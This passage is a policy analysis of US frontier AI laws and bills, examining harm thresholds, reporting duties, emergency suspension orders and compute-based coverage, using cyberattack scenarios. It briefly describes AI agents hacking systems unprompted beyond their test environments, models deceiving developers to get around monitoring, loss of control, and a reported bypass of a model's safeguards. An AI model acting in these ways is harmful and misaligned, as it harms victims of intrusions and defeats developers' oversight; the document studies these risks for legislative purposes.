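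|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Uncertain | Probably passes | Passes |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Probably fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Fails | Probably fails | Passes |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The entries for NotPetya assume that it counts as a single incident. The other three attacks are single incidents under almost any interpretation, although a court would have to decide whether losses at Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers arose from the attack on the carmaker. The $1 billion threshold is high, but a bad attack on one important company could reach it if lost revenue counts. If lost revenue is excluded, a criminal could halt a national industry for a month without reaching the threshold.

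### Cases A, B and C

Case A fails everywhere, since its $400 million loss is below even SB 1047's figure.

The losses in Case B total $1.2 billion, or $30 million for each of the 40 companies. The total would have counted under the July draft of SB 53, and under SB 1047 if the attacks were on critical infrastructure. Under the enacted text of SB 53, a court that counted incidents by victim would find 40, each at 3 percent of the threshold. A court that counted by cause might find a single $1.2 billion incident, especially if the same agents attacked all the companies in the same week.

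Even then, Case B passes only if nearly all of the loss counts. If a quarter of each company's $30 million loss was lost revenue and a court excluded it, each company's loss would fall to $22.5 million and the total to $900 million, which is too little to pass. The regulator therefore has to win the arguments about the incident, the property and human oversight, and it would probably lose the one about human oversight.

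The $5 million loss in Case C would have to be more than 200 times as large.

These uncertainties, like those about human oversight, matter less for planning than for reporting. A model that can spread through networks by itself may be able to contribute to a billion-dollar incident however the threshold is interpreted. But after an attack, someone has to add up the losses, which often take a year to become known, and SB 53 requires a report within 15 days.

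### "Acceptable body counts"

When Anthropic's draft leaked in October 2026, the figures drew more anger than they had in California. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that unnamed critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts and monetise human life". The figures matched those in three state laws, but this time an AI company had proposed them, as a condition for blocking models such as its own.

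Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, gave the main reply in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, writing that a threshold for blocking a release is "not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable". That is logically right. A country that reserves life imprisonment for murder does not thereby approve of burglary. Ordering a model's withdrawal also affects its lawful users, which is a good reason to limit such orders to extreme cases. But Neely added that companies writing their own rules tend to set standards they can meet.

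The phrase "body counts" is also misleading about timing. The power to block a model would depend on a forecast, so the government would not have to wait for 50 people to die.

Cimino similarly defended the threshold, saying it would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools. The liability point answers the charge that smaller harms would go unpunished. The claim about other tools is weaker because, according to Hashim, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. If a law blocks other ways to intervene, its threshold begins to set how much harm the public must tolerate. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

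The complaint has more force against SB 53, which these critics were not discussing. SB 53 uses the same figures to decide which harm from a catastrophic risk a developer must report, and it counts only harm that has already happened. Reporting places little burden on developers and takes nothing away from users, so the argument for a very high bar does not apply. For example, by Snow's account, the law did not require a report of the Hugging Face intrusion.

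The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) was more cautious, finding it "far from clear" whether the California, New York or Illinois laws required OpenAI to report the breach. Its later proposals would remove that doubt by having developers report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not harm results. Developers would also report any death, serious injury or "substantial property damage" to which a model materially contributed within the listed categories. The proposals respond to Executive Order N-9-26, which directs a California agency to recommend amendments to the law.

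OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked California to strengthen it after the intrusion (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Senator Wiener says that Governor Newsom made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would have served better here because it required developers to report certain events that raised the risk of critical harm, even if the events had done no damage yet. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. SB 1047's lower dollar threshold would not have helped, since the intrusion fell far short of that figure too.

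### Small attacks that add up

A per-incident threshold excludes most of the harm that hackers do. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or roughly $19,000 each. Much of this was fraud rather than hacking. For ransomware, Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, initially estimated that victims worldwide paid about $814 million in 2024. Those payments combined are less than the $1 billion that SB 53 requires from one incident, although ransoms are only a small part of what victims lose.

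The single-incident requirement leaves a serious gap if the main effect of AI is to make ordinary attacks cheaper. Suppose a model enables 10,000 extra attacks in a year, each costing its victim $200,000. The added harm is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each attack causes only one five-thousandth of the threshold amount. A developer could foresee this harm and still leave it out of its catastrophic risk assessment.

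Supporters of the high bar can argue that society already has ways to deal with ordinary crime. Police investigate it, insurers spread the cost, and companies protect themselves with backups and software updates, but one enormous failure may overwhelm all of these at once. A hundred attacks on hospitals harm a country less if they are spread over a year than if they all happen in one night. That is a good reason to give a single huge incident more weight than its dollar total alone would justify, but a weak reason to give many small incidents no weight.

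Legislators could add a yearly threshold, so that a risk would count as catastrophic if a model was likely to contribute to more than, say, $5 billion of cyber losses in twelve months. Developers could forecast yearly losses about as well as a single disaster. Proving afterwards that a model had contributed to that much loss would be much harder, because somebody would have to trace thousands of attacks to it, and most victims never learn what tools the attacker used.

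## How likely the harm must be, and what the finding sets in motion

Almost any model that writes good code could, through some imaginable chain of events, contribute to a billion-dollar attack. Laws and bills therefore also set standards for how likely the harm must be, and meeting each standard triggers a consequence. These consequences range in severity from a duty to publish a document to an order to take a model offline.

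### Three standards of likelihood

None of the texts states a probability. SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", a phrase from negligence law. American judges often explain the idea with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is careless to skip a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

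Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a $1 billion attack. The expected loss is $1 million, so skipping a safeguard that removes the risk would be unreasonable if the safeguard cost $200,000, but not if it cost $5 million. Under both bills, the last precaution was to withhold the model, and the lost benefits would count against doing so. A developer could therefore have argued that it was reasonable to release a risky model because it was so useful.

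SB 53 refers instead to a "foreseeable and material risk". A risk is foreseeable if a careful developer could anticipate it. The law doesn't define "material", but in securities cases judges decide whether an event is material to investors by weighing both its probability and its size. By that approach, a 1 percent chance of a billion-dollar attack would probably count. Neither word refers to what would be lost by avoiding the risk, so a developer can't leave a risk out of its framework on the ground that the model's benefits justify it.

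The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase for ordinary duties and requires an "imminent catastrophic risk" for an emergency order. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because "present" describes the risk rather than the harm, a released model that could foreseeably contribute to an enormous attack within the next ten years poses a present risk today. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any model with a catastrophic risk, however distant the harm. A court might resist that reading because it would make the word "imminent" almost meaningless, but courts usually follow a statute's own definitions.

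Federal workplace safety law has a better definition of imminent danger, which is one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the ordinary process is an outside assessor's recommendation followed by the developer's response, which takes up to 30 days. Congress could limit emergency orders to harm that might happen before that process could prevent it.

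| Text | How likely the harm must be | What follows | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047; RAISE Act, June 2025 | "Unreasonable risk" | Withhold the model | The developer |
| SB 53, Illinois SB 315, amended RAISE Act | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Publish a framework and risk summaries | The developer |
| The same three laws, on incidents | The harm, or a listed warning event, has happened | Report the incident | The developer |
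| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Publish a framework; the largest developers also undergo licensed assessment | The developer, then the assessor |
| FRONTIER Act, emergencies | "Present or impending" | Obey a suspension order | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable and imminent | Obey an order blocking the model | A federal court |

### Why a stop order needs a sharper test

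A simple calculation shows why a duty to publish can rest on weaker evidence than a suspension. Suppose a measure costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of H if it is. The measure is worth taking if the probability of the danger, p, satisfies:

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose a hypothetical model might contribute to an attack that causes $10 billion in losses. Assessing the risk and publishing the results costs the developer $5 million and, if the danger is real, prevents a tenth of the loss, or $1 billion. That is worth doing if the probability of the danger being real is above 0.5 percent. Suspending the model for 90 days costs the developer and its users $1 billion and prevents the whole loss, so it is worth doing only if the probability is above 10 percent. Evidence that the probability is between 1 and 15 percent is enough to justify the assessment, but not to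 decide whether to suspend the model.

A vague definition widens that range, because officials may disagree about which attacks count as well as how likely they are. Under SB 53 this causes few problems, because each developer fills in the details by writing its own thresholds, which the law requires it to follow. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic emphasized that developers would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks".

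Most frontier AI legislation relies on duties of this kind. CSIS found four measures that recur in American and foreign texts: keeping a safety framework, disclosing it, assessing a model's dangerous capabilities and reducing the risk. None requires a government to decide that a particular model must be stopped.

SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds, so a developer can choose undemanding ones and easily keep its promises. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations sent a letter asking Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Their objection to companies setting their own rules applies to SB 53. But if the government sets the standard, it also has to define the thresholds precisely, which SB 53 leaves to developers.

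A stop order puts an official's interpretation into effect immediately, so lawful users lose access to the model even if that interpretation is wrong. An official could also use a vague power to punish a company for unrelated reasons. Hashim attributed the caution of Anthropic's draft to the company's experience of being "targeted by a capricious executive branch".

An emergency may not leave time to gather good evidence. One answer is to make the first order short, so that it does less damage if it is mistaken. In the invented example, a 45-day suspension that cost half as much and gave the developer time to remove the danger would be justified if the probability of harm were at least 5 percent.

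### Incidents that need not cause large damage

Reporting is usually less burdensome than suspension, and legislators have written reporting requirements for some events that do no large-scale damage. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act call these events "critical safety incidents". SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act used similar terms for events that increased the risk of a critical harm. The table refers to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it works.

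| Event | SB 1047; RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the model's weights | Reportable if it increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of the model | Reportable if it increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable |
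| The model deceives its developer to get around monitoring | Not listed separately | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The FRONTIER Act would probably require a report in Case C, where an agent did $5 million of damage outside its test environment, because the bill's item on loss of control sets no minimum for damage or injury. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so the developer might argue that it kept control because its staff could have switched off the agent at any moment. That argument is weak, because staff could have done so only after noticing what the agent was doing.

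SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act would probably have required a report too, because no user requested the intrusion and an agent that breaks into other companies unprompted is good evidence of increased risk. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report Case C only if the agent had deceived the developer, and the law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit" such behavior. That exclusion shouldn't apply to a test of hacking skill, which isn't designed to elicit deception, although a developer might argue that a realistic hacking test encourages an agent to hide its activity.

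A wide definition could lead developers to report too many minor incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and a violation can cost up to $1 million a day. A cautious lawyer might therefore file a report every time an agent deletes the wrong folder, which would make the important reports harder to find. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring reports only when a model gains access to a system that its developer had not authorized it to enter. This narrower rule would still cover Case C.

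Reports can also lead to stronger measures. After a critical safety incident, a Commerce Department official could require one of the largest developers to undergo an extra assessment. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The Secretary could also act without a referral. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets out the following procedure:

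1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and orders the developer to suspend or restrict it. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order expires after at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another like it unless the facts have materially changed.
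2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing before the Secretary or a hearing officer whom the Secretary chooses. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order, show that "adequate evidence" supports it, and rule within 30 days of the request.
3. **Final order.** The Secretary makes a full written finding, with facts and reasons, while the provisional order is still in effect. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but needs a new finding based on current facts.
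4. **Lifting the order.** Every order must state what would end it. The Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk is no longer imminent, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days.
5. **Court review.** Once there is a final order, the developer may challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in effect during the case unless the court decides otherwise.
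6. **Penalties.** Violating an order can cost up to $10 million a day. A willful violation is a crime, with up to 10 years in prison.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose the use of its model for 45 days before reaching a judge, or for 135 days under the first two orders combined. The court could then set aside an order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a judge might have to uphold an order even if they would have weighed the evidence differently.

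The bill sets surprisingly loose requirements for the evidence the Secretary needs. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the department has published methods for judging such risks, and the bill never requires it to publish any. Without published methods, the Secretary could suspend a model for its hacking ability without measuring how much it helps attackers. Requiring the department to publish its methods within a year would improve the bill without delaying the first order, because a provisional order needs no technical assessment.

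In Case B, the Secretary could suspend the model only if there were a present or impending risk of another covered incident. The $1.2 billion of damage a gang had already done with the model would not be enough. If the developer banned the gang's accounts and blocked the technique it had used, the Secretary might no longer have grounds for an order, although other gangs could copy the method.

An order can cover just part of a model's use, such as access by certain people or for certain purposes. Unless the Secretary specifies otherwise, it also covers modified copies and later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model and runs it independently doesn't seem to fall into any of these groups, so an emergency order would work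 much better against an online service than against an open-weight release.

### The suspension of June 2026

The federal government has already forced a model offline over cybersecurity concerns without a law of this kind. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let users find software flaws and see how to exploit them.

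The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to explain how the bypass created a present or impending risk of a catastrophe from a single incident, and what Anthropic had to do to regain permission. The bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid that procedure by citing another ground, such as export controls. The developer could then sue and argue that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

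Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it. He notes that it already can in practice, but calls the method it used in June "terrible" and ad hoc, and says it damaged relations with allies. The June suspension is a good argument for having an emergency procedure, even if not the FRONTIER Act's. Without one, officials used a power meant for exports, and a restriction on some users became a suspension for all.

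### A court's permission first

Anthropic's draft bill would reverse the order of events by requiring the Commerce Department to petition a federal court and prove its case first, presumably while the model stayed available. According to Stanciuc, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

Hashim reports that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's conclusions. The judge would decide every question independently, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A finding of imminent catastrophic risk would not fully address that harm, though a supporter could argue that it does,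 because the finding establishes only that the harm would exceed a minimum. A judge balancing the two sides should also consider whether the likely toll was 60 deaths or 60,000.

The draft sets a higher bar for blocking models than Anthropic's public position had. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", in line with SB 53. Quartz reported that the framework also asked Congress for authority to block or delay deployments that posed such risks. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic described the draft as representing the framework's proposals, but the word "imminent" and the role of the court make the draft's blocking power considerably narrower.

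Cimino defended the court's role by comparing it to workplace safety law. He said the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but accepted that the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used it. The comparison is only partly reassuring because, as Mowshowitz points out, a judge in a workplace safety case can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. Mowshowitz also argues that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor model for irreversible mistakes.

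Outside evaluators matter more under the draft because they may be the government's main source of information about a model. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the developer would choose and pay them, and they could certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. If he is right, the department would often lack the evidence the court requires.

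Accounts of the draft also differ on which other powers would remain. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino says it leaves export controls and national security powers in place. Both could be right if the bar applies only to suspensions for catastrophic risk, in which case officials could still do what they did in June.

The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's framework. Cimino promised to revise this part of the draft and said states should keep a role in regulating whether a developer can shut down its model.

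### The kill-switch bill

On July 23, 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a "kill switch", meaning a way to shut a model down. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down or limit its model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call reported that a developer without a kill switch would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order would face up to $20 million a day.

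The bill's two parts need different amounts of evidence. A developer can build a shutdown mechanism without anyone predicting an attack, and may never have to use it. An order to use it raises all the problems of a suspension. The bill leaves many of them to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would decide which companies, models and security incidents are covered. The agency knows more about cyberattacks than most legislators, and could update its rules as models improve. But until it wrote them, nobody could say whether the bill covered Case B, in which the gang controls the agent and the developer could stop the attacks by closing an account.

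### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In September, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

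Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. To suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary needs evidence that the model is dangerous now, but under a duty of care, it may be enough to show that the developer skipped a sensible precaution, such as testing whether users could get around its safeguards. A regulator can often show this from the developer's own records, even if nobody can estimate how likely an attack is. The blocking power would still need its own standard, and the senators had not settled how strong to make it.

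The talks lost momentum quickly. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Soon afterwards, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, including one over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

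The talks were at a standstill by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January. Anthropic's draft leaked less than three weeks later, when the senators had published no text of their own.

### Whether benefits can outweigh the danger

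In routine assessments of the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act requires a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor has to consider the probability and size of both. An emergency order doesn't depend on this comparison, because the definition of imminent catastrophic risk doesn't mention benefits.

Comparing a model's total expected benefits with its total expected harm can excuse a developer from taking cheap precautions. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 10 percent chance of contributing to a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes the FRONTIER Act's test. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would reduce expected losses by $5 billion. Hand's formula would require the safeguard, but the Act's test would not, because the model already passes. A better test would require every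 precaution worth its cost and then require the remaining risk to be acceptable.

The test also counts risks and benefits differently. Catastrophic risk includes only single incidents above the bill's thresholds, while benefits can be of any size or kind. If a model helped criminals commit 10,000 small thefts and helped companies prevent 5,000, the prevented thefts could count as benefits even though the committed ones would not count as catastrophic risk. The bill does not specify a baseline for benefits either. If customers could get nearly the same help from last year's model, only the improvement should count, just as uplift measures only what a model adds for attackers.

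### Counting defenders

Cyberattacks make the question of benefits unusually difficult because a model's skill at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. People who favor counting the net effect can argue that if a model enables $2 billion of extra damage in a year but helps defenders prevent $5 billion, a regulator who considered only the $2 billion might suspend the model and leave the public $3 billion worse off. Repairs also last, because once people install a fix for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw against them, even with a stronger model or an open-weight model that no American agency can suspend.

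Those who would count only the danger argue that the people who gain are often not the people who lose, since a large bank can use a model to inspect all its software while a small clinic may have nobody to run one. They add that developers have an interest in overstating the benefits and hold most of the information about them. A developer can also often provide much of the benefit with less of the danger by giving a model to trusted defenders before releasing it more widely. On this view, a general release should be judged against a limited one, and only the benefits it adds can justify it.

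Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an example of limited release, gives selected organizations access to Mythos models so they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. The models' ability to find these flaws also alarmed legislators. According to LawAI, Representative Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities motivated her to support the proposal that became the FRONTIER Act.

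Anthropic's public ledger of AI-discovered flaws suggests that flaws can be found faster than they are fixed. In a critical review, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to software maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed. Maintainers have to confirm each report, then write and test a repair, and users have to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that still works.

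The figures weaken any claim that finding a flaw amounts to preventing an attack, but they don't show that the project made anyone less safe. The flaws existed before the model found them, some may have been reported too recently to be fixed, and the ledger may be out of date. A count also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as one that could shut down a power grid.

The protection depends largely on how long defenders keep their head start. If maintainers repaired 300 of the remaining flaws each month and attackers obtained an equally capable model after six months, about 3,000 would still be open. An assessor who counted all 4,866 reports as benefits would overstate the protection by more than half. Counting repaired flaws, with extra weight for those in important software, would be more accurate.

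Benefits to defenders matter most when the government is deciding whether to suspend a model, because a suspension would take it away from defenders too. Those benefits are a weak reason to excuse a developer from assessing or reporting a danger, since neither duty deprives defenders of anything. The FRONTIER Act's partial orders could block public access to a model while letting security teams keep using it. But the developer would have to tell the two groups apart, and in June Anthropic could not even distinguish its American users from its foreign ones.

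## Which models are covered: compute, spending and cyber capability

Cases A, B and C assume a frontier model from a large developer. If the gang in Case B had used a model that did not meet the law's coverage trigger, the model's developer would have had no duties under the law, even if the attacks had done $50 billion of damage. Legislators have based coverage triggers on the computing power used in training (compute), the developer's finances, and what the model can do. Only the last measures danger directly, but it is the hardest to test.

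### Counting training operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters through a vast number of additions and multiplications. The California, New York and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act cover a model if that number exceeds 10^26. The EU AI Act uses a figure one-tenth as large, 10^25. For most language models, a developer can estimate the total from two quantities:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

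Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to apply because developers plan their training compute in advance and outsiders can check it against hardware and spending. Regulators don't have to decide what counts as a "cyberattack" or estimate anyone's chance of success. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would take around 290 days to reach the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommended using compute as a first filter to pick out models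 that deserve a closer look, and basing decisions about safeguards on other evidence. SB 53 mostly follows that pattern.

The American figure is conclusive, whereas the European one only creates a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line based on factors such as its test results and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold.

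The texts count training compute differently. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other substantial modification. The EU's count also includes computing used to generate synthetic training data. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act might treat a company as having trained a frontier model if it spent a few thousand dollars adjusting an open-weight model that was already above 10^26 operations. SB 1047 avoided this by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

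### How the link to hacking skill weakens

Models trained with more compute tend to be better at most things, including writing code and finding flaws in it. But several techniques let a developer or an attacker get the same skill from less training compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this in January 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model and about 800,000 examples, most of them from its much larger R1 model. The small model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model by reinforcement learning, it solved 47 percent. Training the distilled model took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, including its original training, which is less than 4 percent of the American threshold. The exam didn't test hacking, but the method isn't specific to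 mathematics.

New York's legislators saw this problem. The June 2025 RAISE Act would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million.

Training methods also improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate has continued, performance that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, would take about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026. This figure is rough, because the study's range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives anything from 5 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25, and the study measured how well models predict text rather than their hacking ability.

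Finally, an attacker can spend computing power when running the model instead of when training it. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of writing a working exploit on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

With 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is 87 percent if the tries are independent. Real tries are not, because a model that misunderstands a program will often misunderstand it every time. But hacking suits repetition unusually well, since the attacker can check whether an exploit works by running it. The computing used for these tries is not included in the count of training operations.

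Developers have already released better models that took less compute to train. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Sara Hooker concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. That conclusion goes a little far, because leading developers also use the more efficient methods, and with bigger budgets, so the models most capable of hacking will probably be above the threshold at any given time. A fixed threshold fails later, when developers need only a tenth as many operations to reach a level of skill that once required 10^26.

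The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to review it at least every two years and publish the result, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The review would have to consider advances in hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more companies can afford 10^26 operations each year and many of their models will be unremarkable. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can train equally dangerous models with less compute, but the official could only report that conclusion. The restriction protects small developers from a regulator who keeps widening the law. Congress could give them nearly the same protection by allowing reductions only after a public finding that models below the threshold had reached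 a stated level of hacking ability.

### Revenue and spending

Most of the American texts add a test of the developer's money, chiefly to spare universities and small companies.

| Text | Financial test | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than $100 million in computing to train the model | One training run |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | More than $100 million in computing for the model, and more than $100 million for all the developer's frontier models | One training run; total to date |
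| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in revenue | One year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Three years |

Money is a fair measure of which developers can afford audits, but a poor measure of which have dangerous models. In 2025, Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion and had no product on sale. If a company like that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would owe only SB 53's lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic information about a released model. It would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's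 framework and audit requirements, because a large developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests. The federal revenue threshold is low, at about $17 million a year, but a laboratory that uses its models only internally may have no revenue.

That gap matters because models can be dangerous before they are sold. For example, OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Congress could close the gap by replacing "and" with "or" for developers whose spending is very high.

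There is a better argument for looking at the company as well as the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law would apply to how a company runs its tests and guards its unreleased models, whichever model turns out to be dangerous. It would also still work if training methods changed, because distillation can reduce a model's training compute but not the company's research budget. But like any financial threshold, it would miss a small developer with a capable hacking model.

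### The veto of SB 1047

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, his main objection included a warning about smaller, specialized models. He wrote that a bill regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system operated in a high-risk setting.

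Supporters replied that if small models may also be dangerous, the law should cover them too rather than leave large ones unregulated. Senator Wiener said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Newsom's two complaints are also in tension, since he faulted the bill both for covering too few models and for covering harmless uses of the models it did cover.

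On hacking, events since then mostly favor the supporters. The espionage campaign of 2025, the Mythos models and the intrusion at Hugging Face all involved general-purpose models from leading developers, not small specialized ones. Newsom's warning could still come true through distillation. An expert group he convened after the veto concluded in June 2025 that training compute was the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds, though best combined with other measures. Three months later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure.

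### Capability in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 was the first federal text to define covered models by what they could do. A "dual-use foundation model" had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples, including enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations". Models with safeguards still met the definition, which was sensible because users often find ways around safeguards.

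In practice, this definition had little effect on which models had to be reported. The order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until then, it required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The department's proposed rule of September 2024 kept the 10^26 threshold. No official ever had to judge whether a model could enable a powerful cyber operation, and President Trump revoked the order before the rule became final.

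### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention compute. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

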